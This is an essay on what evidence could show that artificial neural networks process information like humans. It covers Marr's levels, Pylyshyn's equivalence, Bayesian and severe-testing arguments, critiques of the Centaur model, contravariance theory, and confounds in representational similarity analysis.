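# What Evidence Would Show That Neural Networks Process Information Like Humans?

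## What does it mean to say that a network processes information like a human?

Artificial neural networks, the computer systems behind today's chatbots and image recognisers, get their name from a loose analogy with nerve cells. Neuroscientists model the brain's visual areas with networks that label photographs, while AI researchers and commentators say that neural networks see, read or reason much as people do. Such a claim can mean at least seven different things, and evidence for one may not support another.

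### Inside a network, and inside a brain

A network consists of simple units arranged in layers, which transform the input in successive stages. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) describes each unit as a weighted sum of its inputs followed by an activation function that turns the sum into an output. A unit with inputs $x_1$ to $x_n$ produces $f(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$, where the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ are adjustable numbers and $f$ is a fixed, simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. This output is called the unit's activation. In an image network, the first layer receives pixel values, each later layer receives the activations of the layer before it, and the last layer gives a score for each possible label.

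The weights start out more or less random. During training, the network receives an example, a loss function scores how wrong its output is, and gradient descent slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that would have made the output less wrong. After many repetitions, the network can label photographs or, if it is a language model, predict the next word or piece of a word. Nobody writes down the method it should use. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when billions of weights are set this way, it is hard to work out what a single weight is for or what procedure the whole network follows.

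In favourable cases, researchers can see some of the procedure a network follows. In *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics*, Grujičić and Illari describe how convolutional networks, the usual kind in studies of vision, first detect edges, then curves and more complex shapes built from edges. Pooling layers help the network recognise an object despite changes in its size and position, and a final stage maps the detected features to a label.

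A representation is an internal state that carries information about something and that later processing uses. Under Freiesleben's criterion, part of a network represents a concept if it becomes active when instances of the concept appear and if removing or altering it changes what the network can do with the concept. A group of units that responds to pictures of wheels meets only the first condition if removing it changes none of the network's answers.

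Anyone with access to a network's weights can read every activation exactly and rerun the network at will, but no method gives this kind of access to a brain. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which lag nerve activity by several seconds. It can cover the whole brain, but each measured point is a cube a few millimetres across that holds hundreds of thousands of neurons or more. Electrodes track voltage millisecond by millisecond. A fine electrode inside the tissue records the spikes of single neurons, while one resting on the brain's surface records the summed activity of very many. Surgeons place such electrodes in people almost only for medical reasons, often to treat epilepsy, so most single-neuron data come from animals. Electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) and magnetic sensors around the head (magnetoencephalography, or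 MEG) need no surgery and keep the fine timing, but they blur together signals from different places.

### Seven claims and what follows from them

To say that a network is like a person may be to say that the two

- give the same answers,
- make the same errors,
- contain the same information internally,
- have the same similarity structure, meaning that they treat the same pairs of things as alike or different,
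- go through the same intermediate steps,
- learn things in the same order, or
- have the same concepts.

If two systems give the same answer to every question, they also make the same errors. But studies often report accuracy, and matching accuracy is a much weaker similarity. Two systems that each label 90 of 100 photographs correctly may have no mistakes in common. The essay *Language models are different from humans, and that's okay* makes this point against a familiar defence of language models, that people make things up and contradict themselves too. Every system makes errors, so the evidence about mechanism comes from which errors it makes and in what pattern.

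The same model can behave like a person on one task but not on another. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in text. A person who counts one letter at a time has no reason to find 29 harder. But GPT-4's errors in judging probabilities were much like people's. Its probabilities for related events did not add up as they should, and its repeated estimates of the same event varied most for intermediate probabilities, as human estimates do.

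Shared internal information is the easiest of the seven claims to satisfy. The pixels of a photograph already contain all the information that an image network can extract from them, because each layer can only transform what it receives. The claim is more interesting if a simple readout can extract the information, or if later steps use it. Shared similarity structure is a stronger requirement. If the distances between responses match exactly in two systems, the two sets of responses have the same shape, so a linear readout can extract the same information from either, at least for the stimuli in question. But two systems can carry the same information without matching distances, because stretching one dimension of a representation changes the distances without losing information. Both comparisons describe a single stage of processing, so they reveal little about how the system reached that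 stage or what it does next.

Strictly, the claim that a network processes information like a human means that the two share intermediate steps. If they also share the last step, they reach the same answer, but reaching the same answer doesn't guarantee that they share the steps. Shared steps don't imply a shared history either, since a programmer can type in a procedure that a child needs a year to learn. A shared order of learning is also weak evidence of shared steps, because many kinds of learners pick up common and easy things first.

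Concepts are the hardest item on the list to define. Freiesleben sets aside the question of what they are and describes what having one involves: someone with a concept can tell fairly well what falls under it and can perform certain tasks with it. Two people can both have the concept of multiplication in this sense but multiply by different methods, so sharing a concept does not imply using the same steps.

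### Marr's levels and Pylyshyn's two kinds of equivalence

Most discussions of process use a scheme that the neuroscientist David Marr published in 1982. The computational level describes what problem a system solves, the algorithmic level describes the representations and steps it uses to solve it, and the implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out those steps. Marr's own example was a cash register, which computes addition, so the order of the items doesn't affect the total. Its algorithm might add column by column with carrying or count up one unit at a time, and its parts might be gears or chips. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) illustrates the implementation level with Python code on a laptop, C++ on a PC and a person sorting index cards by hand.

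Philosophers use the term multiple realizability for the idea that different mechanisms can perform the same function. *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* (McGrath and Russin, 2024) uses the example of chess, which people can play on a board, on a computer or with coconuts in the sand. The same algorithm can run on different devices, so running on silicon does not rule out a network processing information like a person. But giving the same answers as a person does not show that a network processes information in the same way, since many algorithms can compute the same function.

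McGrath and Russin argue that facts about hardware can be relevant to how the mind works. The shape of chess pieces teaches nothing to someone who already knows the rules, but it can help someone who is trying to work them out by watching. That person could notice that the eight pieces in the front row look alike and infer that they probably move alike. Researchers who study minds and networks are also trying to work out rules they don't yet know.

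The standard terms for the difference between giving the same answers and using the same methods come from the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they produce the same output for every input. They are strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations, which Pylyshyn called the functional architecture. The objection in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) to judging a model's human-likeness by its outputs concerns weak equivalence, since a system that thinks and one that does not could perform equally well.

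Psychologists can observe only behaviour, but Pylyshyn's 1984 chapter *Constraining Functional Architecture* argues that they can still establish more than weak equivalence, because some behaviour gives clues to how the rest was produced. One clue is relative processing time. Total time depends on the machine, but how time grows with the input is a property of the algorithm. A program that can fetch an entry directly by name takes about as long with a thousand entries as with ten. If the same lookup is emulated on a machine that stores everything on one long tape, the time it takes grows as the square of the number of entries.

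Intermediate states are another clue. Psychologists look for them by asking people to think aloud or by tracking their eyes, though people skip steps and invent neat explanations afterwards. Errors are a third clue. Pylyshyn cites a model called BUGGY, which traces children's seemingly careless subtraction errors to small, consistent rules. A child who always takes the smaller digit from the larger in each column will answer 45 to 52 − 17, and will make the same mistake on the next problem.

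Pylyshyn knew that timing can mislead. People asked to scan across an imagined map take longer over longer distances, which looks like a basic property of mental images. But the effect disappeared when experimenters asked only for the compass bearing of the second place from the first. Apparently the participants had been taking as long as they thought a real scan would take. A further requirement, then, is that a basic operation should not change with a person's beliefs and goals.

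*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* raises a more general objection, that neither timing nor verbal reports can favour one computational model over another unless the states in the models correlate with types of brain state. Pylyshyn's chapter concedes that any inference from timing must also assume that more steps take longer, and defends this assumption by noting that different methods keep converging on the same results. That seems a fair defence for well-studied tasks, but the assumption needs its own justification in any new comparison between a person and a network.

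### Two ways to multiply 47 by 36

Suppose two systems multiply 47 by 36. One splits both numbers into tens and units, works out the four partial products and adds them (1,200 + 240 + 210 + 42 = 1,692). The other rounds 47 up to 50, multiplies by 36 to get 1,800, and subtracts the extra 3 × 36 = 108, which also gives 1,692. If both work carefully, they will give the same answer to every problem, so tests of accuracy won't distinguish them, but other observations will.

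| Observation | Partial products | Rounding and correcting |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to 47 × 36 | 1,692 | 1,692 |
| Numbers on the way | 1,200, 240, 210, 42 | 1,800, 108 |
| Time for 49 × 36 against 46 × 36 | About equal | 49 × 36 is quicker |
| A typical slip on 47 × 36 | 1,503 (21 in place of 210) | 1,908 (adds 108 instead of subtracting) |
| Best guess if interrupted | Well short, e.g. 1,440 | Close, 1,800 |

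The timing predictions follow from the steps each method requires. With partial products, 49 × 36 and 46 × 36 both need four small multiplications, so they should take about the same time. With rounding, 46 × 36 should take longer, because its correction is 4 × 36, which must itself be worked out, while the correction for 49 × 36 is just 36. The prediction concerns the difference between two problems, so it holds however fast the system is. One wrong answer of 1,908 could be an accident, but corrections in the wrong direction over fifty problems would be hard to explain that way.

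Applying these tests to a network takes some care. A language model that answers at once, without written working, passes its input through the same layers for both problems, so response time does not distinguish them. An experimenter could instead look for the layer at which the answer first becomes readable, but would then have to argue that depth in a network corresponds to time in a person. Nor can the experimenter simply rely on the model's explanation of its answer. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) describes the written reasoning of current models as a partial and unreliable record of what produced the answer. Psychologists have much the same problem with people who think aloud. With a network, however, an experimenter can also search the activations for 1,800 and check whether changing that state changes the answer.

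The way a task is done can distinguish people from AI systems that perform it equally well. In *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus and Hardy (2026) gave both groups tasks in decision-making, working memory and planning. With performance matched, a classifier that used features of the process scored an average of 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Training a model on large numbers of human choices made its process more human-like. Training it on process measures for a particular task helped further, but most of that extra gain disappeared on other tasks.

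Centaur, a language model trained on more than ten million choices from 160 psychology experiments, is the best-known attempt of this kind. It predicts people's choices in new tasks better than models designed for those tasks, which is an achievement in matching people's answers. But Richardson and colleagues cite a finding that it often still fits people's choices after the experimenter has removed the task instructions or made them misleading. The people had chosen by following the original instructions, which Centaur could not have been doing in those cases.

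### Which humans, on what task, at what grain

People also differ in how they multiply. Some always use partial products, some round, and a single person may round for 49 × 36 but not for 44 × 36. Averaging the response times of a mixed group would give a mild advantage for 49 × 36 that may describe nobody in the group. If so, a network that matched the average perfectly would process information like no actual human. Freiesleben's definition of a human concept goes to the other extreme, because it requires only that one person uses the concept and can communicate about it. By that standard, a network could have many human concepts that most people lack.

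The answer also depends on how finely one describes the steps. The two methods of multiplying are the same process if described as "break the problem into easier products and combine them", but they differ if described by their partial results. At a finer grain still, two people who both use partial products may differ in how they recall 7 × 6. Pylyshyn repeats a warning from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, pioneers of the computer simulation of thought, that a description can be so coarse that a single step conceals the real problem-solving, or so fine that individual steps look arbitrary because the reason for them lies in a larger plan.

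Richardson and colleagues think Pylyshyn's own standard is too strict for comparing brains with machines, because a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, is unlikely to run the same algorithm as a brain and doesn't need to. They would count two systems as strongly equivalent if both show seven broad features of intelligent activity, including trial and revision, tolerance of uncertainty and responsiveness to feedback. These features are reasonable to measure, but they are so broad that Richardson and colleagues find the same cycle of trial and revision in honeybee swarms and slime moulds. A match on these features therefore leaves almost entirely open whether a network multiplies, reads or recognises a face the way a person does.

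To be testable, a claim that a network processes information like a human must specify the people, the task and the level of detail being compared. For instance, one might claim that a certain model and adults who learned partial products at school go through the same partial results when they multiply two-digit numbers without paper. Evidence that the model computes 1,800 on its way to 1,692, and uses it, would count against this claim, because 1,800 is not one of the partial products.

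## When does a match between model and human count as evidence?

The usual argument that a network processes information like humans is based on a correlation between its activity and fMRI measurements from people looking at the same photographs, or between its answers and theirs. Guest and Martin (2023) put this argument into formal logic in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* and found a familiar fallacy in it.

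### The direction of the inference

Researchers often argue from the premise that if a model correlates with human behaviour or brain data, then it does what humans do. They show that a model correlates with such data and conclude that it does what humans do. The argument is logically valid, but Guest and Martin suggest that nobody in the field explicitly believes the first premise, which ignores multiple realizability, the possibility that different mechanisms produce the same behaviour. For example, two clocks may have identical faces while one runs on clockwork and the other on a chip.

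Researchers can defend the premise that if a model processes information as humans do, it will correlate with human data. But this premise doesn't imply that a model that correlates with human data processes information as humans do. Drawing that conclusion affirms the consequent, like concluding that it has rained because the street is wet, when a cleaning lorry may have wet it.

Guest and Martin also notice that researchers apply the original premise selectively. Anyone who believes that a correlation with human choices makes a network human-like should be troubled by adversarial images, which are altered so slightly that people see no difference. A network may label such an image of a panda "gibbon", yet researchers seldom conclude that the network was never human-like. They usually say that it needs different training or a better design. Correctly stated, the premise is that human-like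 models always match human data. A model that doesn't match is therefore not human-like, so failures should count for more than successes. In practice, a mismatch is rarely conclusive, because noisy scans or unsuitable training data can also cause one.

Deductive validity is a very high standard, though. Theories in every science gain support from predictions that come true, and all of this support would be fallacious if it were meant as deduction. Guest and Martin say they don't advocate deductive rules for inductive problems, but they hold that probabilistic inference is subject to the same constraints. Their objection is fair when an argument merely replaces "therefore" with "therefore probably". A proper probabilistic argument also needs an estimate of how likely the match would have been if the claim were false.

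### How much a match should change one's mind

Call the hypothesis that a model uses the same process as people S, the hypothesis that it uses a different one D, and a match M. Bayes's rule gives the probability of S after a match:

$$P(S \mid M) = \frac{P(M \mid S)\,P(S)}{P(M \mid S)\,P(S) + P(M \mid D)\,P(D)}$$

Suppose that S, the hypothesis that a model uses the human process, has a probability of 0.2 before the test, and that models using the human process pass 90% of the time. Among 1,000 models, 200 use the human process and 180 of those pass. If models with a different process pass 60% of the time, 480 of the other 800 pass too, so a pass raises the probability of S to only 180/660, or about 0.27. If models with a different process pass only 5% of the time, 40 of the 800 pass, and a pass raises the probability to about 0.82. A failure lowers it to about 0.06 in the first case and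 0.03 in the second.

The likelihood ratio, which is the chance of a match under S divided by the chance under D, is 1.5 for the easy test and 18 for the hard one. It would take about seven passes on independent easy tests to equal one pass on the hard test, and easy tests often aren't independent. For example, an image network that recognises cows by the grass behind them can pass a whole series of tests because of that one confound, so the later passes add almost no evidence.

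The pass rate under D is the hardest number to estimate, because D covers every process that people don't use. In practice, researchers have to name some rival processes and work out how often each would pass. For the two multiplication methods described above, correct answers have a likelihood ratio of 1, but repeated corrections in the wrong direction would have a very high ratio in favour of rounding.

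The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo reaches a similar conclusion without assigning probabilities to hypotheses. In *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*, Mayo (2026) states a minimal requirement for evidence. Data that agree with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method was very unlikely to find flaws in the claim even if there were any. A test's severity depends on the whole method, including which comparisons the researchers chose to run and report. In the example, the hard test would detect a different process 95% of the time and the easy test only 40% of the time.

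Mayo was commenting on a 2023 paper by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, who argue that many celebrated matches between deep networks and people fail even this minimal requirement. Deep networks have millions of adjustable weights and can solve a task in many ways, so a good fit rules out little. Researchers often compare several models and favour the one that predicts human data best, but some model will come first even if none works like a person. Bowers and colleagues instead call for experiments that vary one feature at a time. Some apparent similarities between networks and people disappear in such experiments.

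### Centaur's record

Centaur, the model trained on human choices, is a good case for these ideas because it did so well on the usual measure. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) started from Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's open language model. They rewrote the 160 experiments, which had 60,092 participants, as plain text and called the collection Psych-101. They then trained Llama to predict each choice from the text before it, scoring it only on the words that recorded a human response. They left the original weights unchanged and added new ones amounting to 0.15% of the total. Training took about five days on a single graphics processor.

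For the main test, Binz and colleagues held back 10% of the participants. They scored each model by its average negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the model gives more probability to what people actually chose. Centaur scored 0.44, specialised cognitive models 0.56 and the original Llama 0.58. These scores correspond to geometric average probabilities of about 0.64, 0.57 and 0.56 for the actual choice. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur won in "all but one experiment". Critics usually describe this as a win in 159 of 160 experiments, but the paper's chart shows fewer than 160 separate comparisons because it merges studies that used the same task and omits those for which the team had no specialised model.

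A model could easily pass this test using a different process from the one people use. People who have just pressed the left key three times may tend to press it again, or to switch, and a model can use such habits to predict the next choice without any grasp of the task. Llama predicted choices almost as well as the specialised models before any training on Psych-101, which suggests that continuing the pattern in a text can account for much of this accuracy.

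Binz and colleagues also ran harder tests. They replaced the spaceships in one task with magic carpets, added a third option to a gambling task that Centaur had seen only with two or more than three options, and tried logical reasoning, which they had kept out of the training data. Centaur predicted people's choices better than Llama in all three tests. It also beat a specialised model in the first two, but there was no specialised model for the third. These results count against the idea that Centaur had memorised particular experiments, but habits of repeating or switching choices could carry over to a new story or a third option.

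The simulations are better evidence against that rival explanation. In them, Centaur played a task with only its own earlier choices as history, so it had no human sequence to continue. In a task with two slot machines, it earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people. It also showed a similar tendency to try the option it had less information about, which many language models lack. A model that only repeated or alternated its choices would be unlikely to produce these results. But the task was part of the training data, and many learning rules would earn about as many points.

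### What the critics changed

Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, separated the task description from the record of earlier choices. Centaur still beat specialised models when it was given no task description, but did worse than them on other tasks when it was given no choice history. Xie and Zhu conclude that much of Centaur's advantage comes from dependencies between successive choices.

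Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur with the missing and misleading instructions mentioned earlier, using the four tasks where it had fitted people best. The misleading instruction was to answer J every time. In a third condition, they removed everything except the sequence of choices. Centaur beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two of the four with only the choices. It did best with the original text on every task, so it was using some of the context.

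The false instructions seem to me the weakest of the three manipulations. Centaur predicts what a person did next, and the transcript still showed someone pressing various keys in response to various payoffs. A good predictor should infer that this person wasn't obeying the order to press J, and ignore the order. The bare sequences are harder to explain away. A model that isn't told whether the choices concern gardens or gambling can't be weighing the evidence as the participants did, yet Centaur still beat specialised models on two tasks without that information. At least on those tasks, then, we can learn very little about process from a win over the specialised models. The habits that Centaur exploits are real features of human behaviour, but most of these experiments were designed to study something else.

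Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, tested whether Centaur shares human limits. In a digit-span task, where people repeat back a list of digits, most manage about seven, but Centaur often recalled 256 correctly. No person can respond in one millisecond, but in a reaction-time task Centaur gave accurate responses with that stated time, or any other time the experimenters asked for.

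The digit result is a severe test in Mayo's sense. If Centaur's short-term memory worked like a person's, it would almost never recall 256 digits, while a language model with access to every digit in its input should do so easily. The result therefore nearly rules out a human-like process for this task. It doesn't refute the narrower claim that Centaur predicts choices well in ordinary experiments. The millisecond responses are weaker evidence, because Centaur generated those times as text and they don't measure how long it took to respond.

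*Nature*, which had published Centaur, declined to publish this critique. In a comment on Mayo's post, Bowers quotes the editor as saying that Centaur's developers had acknowledged it isn't a theory, and that nobody should expect it to match people in extreme situations. *eLife* objected that the criticism depended on one result, which different training data might change. Bowers answers that it is hardly extreme to expect a model of human memory to have a limited memory, and that the model *Nature* published failed, whatever a future model might do. His second answer seems right to me, because *eLife*'s point would defend language models in general but not Centaur.

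Marcel Binz, first author of the Centaur paper, told The New York Times (2025) that the system doesn't yet offer a new theory of the mind, "at least not out of the box", but he hopes it can serve as a benchmark for theories. The paper gives an example. In a study where people chose between products using expert ratings, the team looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and a simple rule did not. In these cases people had often picked the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. When the team changed the rule to allow for this, it fitted the choices about as well as Centaur did and was still easy to understand. Centaur's predictions helped the team find an explanation without assuming that Centaur reaches its answers as people do.

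*Not Even Wrong* (2025) makes a more basic objection, that the same recipe could model any behaviour, including behaviour no human produced. If so, a good fit after training is weak evidence about what kind of system produced the data. Nobody has shown that the recipe would fail if it were given ten million choices made by another kind of agent. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur predicted human players in economic games much better than artificial ones, 64% against 35%, just as people do, but they tested it after it had been trained on human choices.

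By early 2026 the Centaur team had not published a reply to Liu and Ding, and it had not responded to questions from the news site Live Science when its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* appeared. In that article, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, says that four tasks don't refute the wider programme but do shift the burden of proof, which I think is fair.

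### Do journals prefer similarities?

Bowers and colleagues think that severe tests are rare partly because reviewers don't reward them. Their 2023 paper lists cases in which reviewers and editors said that showing a difference between networks and people was not enough for publication, and asked for a "solution", meaning a model that does match people. Bowers has since added the rejections of the Centaur critique and of MindSet: Vision, a toolbox for testing networks on classic psychological experiments. Two machine-learning conferences rejected the toolbox three times in total, and one reviewer complained that testing the models didn't make it clear how to improve them.

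Such a preference would weaken published matches as evidence. Suppose a team runs ten independent tests and publishes one that the model passed. If a model that uses a different process from humans has a 5% chance of passing each test, it has a 40% chance of passing at least one. The published match should then raise the probability of a shared process from 0.2 to about 0.38, rather than to 0.82 as it would if the team had run only one test. A reader who doesn't know about the other nine tests can't make this correction.

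It is unclear how strong the preference is. The evidence comes from authors describing their own rejections, and journals reject most papers of every kind. Journals do publish some criticism. For example, Bowers and colleagues published a long critique of network models of vision in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, with commentaries from other researchers. The benchmark project Brain-Score has also run a competition for tests that make models fail. Stronger evidence would come from sending reviewers two versions of the same study, one reporting a match and one a mismatch, and comparing their recommendations. Mayo suggests that researchers stop calling such mismatches "negative results", since in statistics a negative result usually means that a study found nothing. A clear difference between a network and people is a finding that may refute a claim.

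### A language for hypotheses

Many researchers who build these models accept that prediction isn't enough but think critics are wrong to treat neural networks as a single theory. *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis* (Golan, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes networks as a language for expressing hypotheses about computation. Unlike a verbal theory, a network performs the task and makes a prediction for any input, so researchers can test it on natural photographs as well as laboratory stimuli. When one network fails, they can change its structure, training data or goal and test the new hypothesis. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (Doerig, Sommers and colleagues, 2023) similarly treats modelling brains and behaviour with networks as a research programme rather than a single theory.

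Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023), in *Going after the bigger picture*, add that predicting the data is necessary for a good model, though not sufficient. They also argue that some of the early studies Bowers and colleagues count as mere prediction did manipulate features independently. One of these, by Op de Beeck and Bracci themselves, varied the shapes of objects separately from their categories. They say the older psychological models that critics admire are elegant but much narrower, and can't start from an actual image. Bowers and colleagues reply that they never asked anyone to abandon networks. They dispute that a serious model of vision must be able to process images, and object to the field relying on a single approach.

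Golan and colleagues are right that no single failure can refute neural networks in general, any more than a false sentence refutes English. By the same reasoning, a network that predicts human choices is evidence only for that network, just as one that confuses a panda with a gibbon is evidence only against that network. A researcher who credits successes to networks in general but blames failures on particular designs brings back the asymmetry that Guest and Martin complained about.

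### Do hard tasks leave only one way to succeed?

The most ambitious reply is that a match on the right kind of task is strong evidence. In 2024 the philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins proposed that the harder a task is, the fewer ways a network of a given size can do it, so any two systems that succeed are more likely to be alike. They called this the contravariance principle. In the earlier example, a harder task would lower the pass rate of models that use a different process from humans. If that rate fell from 60% to 20%, a match would raise the probability of a shared process from 0.2 to 0.53, rather than to 0.27.

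Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turned the idea into theorems. They compare the activity $z$ of corresponding layers in two networks, A and B. The layers are weakly similar if a linear map plus a constant converts one into the other for every input $x$ in the task, without merging activity patterns that were distinct:

$$z^B(x) = T z^A(x) + a$$

A and B are strongly similar if each unit in A is a rescaled copy of a unit in B. This is much more demanding than requiring a linear map between them, because a linear map can mix many units together.

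The first theorem concerns two neighbouring layers at which the networks are weakly similar. In many networks a unit outputs zero until its input becomes positive, so its response has a kink at zero. A linear map can't remove the kink. If the two networks still correspond linearly after this step, their kinks must fall in the same places, which means that the units themselves correspond. This only works for units that the task actually uses, so the guarantee depends on how many it needs:

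$$\text{share of matched units} \ge \frac{m}{d}$$

Here $d$ is the number of units in A's layer, and $m$ is the smallest number a network of this design needs there to reach a given accuracy on the task. If $d$ is 1,000 and $m$ is 700, at least 70% of the layer's units have a counterpart in the other network. If $m$ is 50, the theorem guarantees only 5%.

Under the second theorem, if A and B are weakly similar at a final layer and no layer contains redundant units, strong similarity spreads backwards through all the earlier layers being compared. The exceptions occupy a vanishingly small part of the space of possible weights. Yamins and Nayebi call this backward spread zippering. They conclude that when networks and brains are both minimal solutions to a hard enough task, similarity between them is probably inevitable.

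The starting condition is that the final layers match, which is stricter than both systems succeeding at the task. Two equally accurate image networks that make different mistakes don't meet it, and neither do a network and a person who disagree about an altered picture of a panda, if such pictures belong to the task. Yamins and Nayebi also prove a version for approximate matches, but the error can grow at each layer going back from the final one. If it could double at each of ten layers, the squared error in their formula could grow by a factor of about a million, and the guarantee would be useless unless the final match were almost perfect. They have not yet calculated the relevant constants for real networks.

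The argument also assumes that neither system has redundant units. Large networks often have far more weights than they seem to need. Yamins and Nayebi answer that a network can have many spare weights and still use most of the units in a layer. They add that larger language models keep improving, which suggests that these models use the extra capacity. This answer is plausible, but it doesn't measure how many units are redundant. For brains, they only speculate that evolution would favour minimal circuits because they save energy. They also leave open whether training steers networks towards the exceptional cases, though they see no reason why it should.

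I think the larger problem is what "hard" means, because in the theorem a task's difficulty depends on the kind of network that performs it. Almost no one can remember 256 digits, but a language model can easily recall them when they are in its input, so its success isn't evidence of a human process. Chess is hard by any ordinary standard, but programs that search millions of positions a second play it very differently from grandmasters. The principle is most convincing for two systems with similar limits on memory, time and size, and critics say Centaur and its users don't share such limits.

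A task can also be easier than it looks, and $m$ depends on the easiest way to reach a given score. Centaur could predict some of people's choices in 160 experiments from the sequence of key presses alone, without the model of memory, learning and decision-making that the task seems to require. An experimenter who appeals to contravariance must first show that no such shortcut is available.

Based on their theory, Yamins and Nayebi recommend that neuroscientists use complex, natural tasks instead of simplified ones, because simple tasks have too many solutions. This seems to conflict with the advice of critics like Bowers and colleagues, who want controlled experiments because natural tasks are full of confounds. Researchers can combine the two approaches by training a network on a hard natural task and then testing it with stimuli that separate the rival explanations. They could also test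 the theory itself. They would estimate $m$ by narrowing a layer until the network can no longer do its task, then check whether tasks that need more of the layer produce networks more like the brain. If they don't, success on a hard task is weaker evidence of a shared process than the contravariance argument implies.

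## What does a high representational similarity score show?

Much of the evidence that image networks resemble the visual brain comes from representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares two systems by whether the same pairs of stimuli produce similar or different responses in each. A high score means that the pattern of similarities and differences is much the same in both systems for the stimuli tested. Systems that work in very different ways can meet that condition, so a high score is not enough to show that a network processes images as the brain does, though researchers often interpret it that way.

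### From responses to a score

The experimenter shows the same pictures to both systems and records a pattern of responses to each one. For a network, the pattern is a list of activations from one layer. For a brain, it is a list of measurements from one region. The next step is to work out how different the patterns are for every pair of pictures. A common choice of distance is

$$d_{ij} = 1 - r(x_i, x_j)$$

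where $x_i$ is the pattern for picture $i$ and $r$ is the correlation between two patterns. The distance is 0 if the two patterns rise and fall together across the units and 2 if they are exact opposites.

These distances fill a dissimilarity matrix, a table with one row and one column per picture. Each distance appears twice in the table, so 92 pictures give 4,186 distances, one for each pair. The experimenter correlates one system's distances with the other's, often using only their rank order. The resulting RSA score is 1 if both systems put all the pairs in the same order, and close to 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

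The experimenter doesn't have to decide which unit in the network corresponds to which neuron. A layer of 4,096 units and a brain region measured at 300 points both become a 92-by-92 table. The same procedure can compare fMRI data with recordings from single neurons, or a monkey's brain with people's judgments of similarity. Encoding models, by contrast, need a fitted mapping from one system to the other.

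A dissimilarity matrix does not show which units responded, or what about two pictures made the responses differ. Correlation distance also leaves out the overall strength of a response, and a rank correlation leaves out how much larger one distance is than another.

### Four pictures

Suppose system A codes only whether a picture contains an animal or a vehicle, and system B codes only whether the ground is grass or road. In each system, two pictures are 0.1 apart if they match on the feature it codes and 1 apart if they differ. The first set of four pictures shows a cat and a dog, each on grass, and a car and a van, each on a road. In the second set, the cat and the car are on grass, and the dog and the van are on a road.

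| Pair | System A, both sets | System B, first set | System B, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Car and van | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Dog and van | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Cat and van | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog and car | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correlation with A | | 1 | −0.5 |

With the first set, the two systems have identical matrices and a perfect score, although one does not respond to the ground and the other responds only to the ground. With the second set, no pair that is close in A is close in B, and the score falls to −0.5 even though neither system has changed.

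The score is negative partly because there are so few pictures. With ten pictures of each combination of object and ground, it would be about −0.03, as expected for two unrelated codes. But even an imperfect confound can inflate the score. With 50 animals and 50 vehicles, 90% of them on their usual ground, A and B would still score 0.64.

*Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "mimic effect" for a high score that different systems get because of a confound in the stimuli, and "modulation effect" for a change in the same two systems' score when the stimuli change. In the example, the score of 1 is a mimic effect, and the fall to −0.5 is a modulation effect.

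### Networks that recognise a single pixel

The simplest simulation by Dujmović and colleagues uses points on a plane instead of pictures. In one system, the similarity of two points depends on the straight-line distance between them. In the other, it depends on the angle between them, measured from the origin. When the researchers drew 50 points around (1, 8) and 50 around (8, 1), the clusters were separated by both distance and angle, and the two systems' similarity matrices were highly correlated. When they moved the clusters to (1, 1) and (8, 8), which are far apart but in the same direction from the origin, the correlation was low.

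In a similar experiment, they trained VGG-16, a standard network for labelling photographs, on small pictures in ten categories and measured the distances between the categories in its last convolutional layer. They then added one pixel to every picture, at a position that indicated its category. They chose the ten positions so that the distances between them correlated above 0.9 with the distances they had measured between the categories.

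A second network, trained on the marked pictures, classified them perfectly but performed near chance once the pixel was removed, because it had learned nothing useful except how to find the pixel. Yet on marked pictures, its RSA score with the normal network was close to the score between two normally trained networks. The score fell sharply when the distances between pixel positions were unrelated or negatively related to the category distances.

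Dujmović and colleagues also applied this method to brain data, using recordings from two macaques shown 3,200 images in eight categories. The recordings came from inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late stage of visual processing that is important for recognising objects. Networks that relied entirely on a white patch of 5 by 5 pixels matched the animals' IT as closely as a network trained normally on the images did, provided the patches were in the right places.

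In these two simulations, the researchers had fitted the positions to the matrix they wanted to match, so a high score is not very surprising. Their last simulation avoided this problem. For a well-known set of pictures of people, animals and objects, they ignored the brain data and placed the pixels by category. Pixels for animate things were close together, and within those, pixels for faces were closer to each other than to pixels for bodies. On average across five such arrangements, the resulting networks matched human IT as well as normally trained networks did, while networks with randomly placed pixels scored significantly lower. Most features of natural objects follow the same hierarchy of categories. Dogs resemble cats more than ships in shape, colour and texture, so a network that uses only texture could have much the same geometry as a brain that uses shape.

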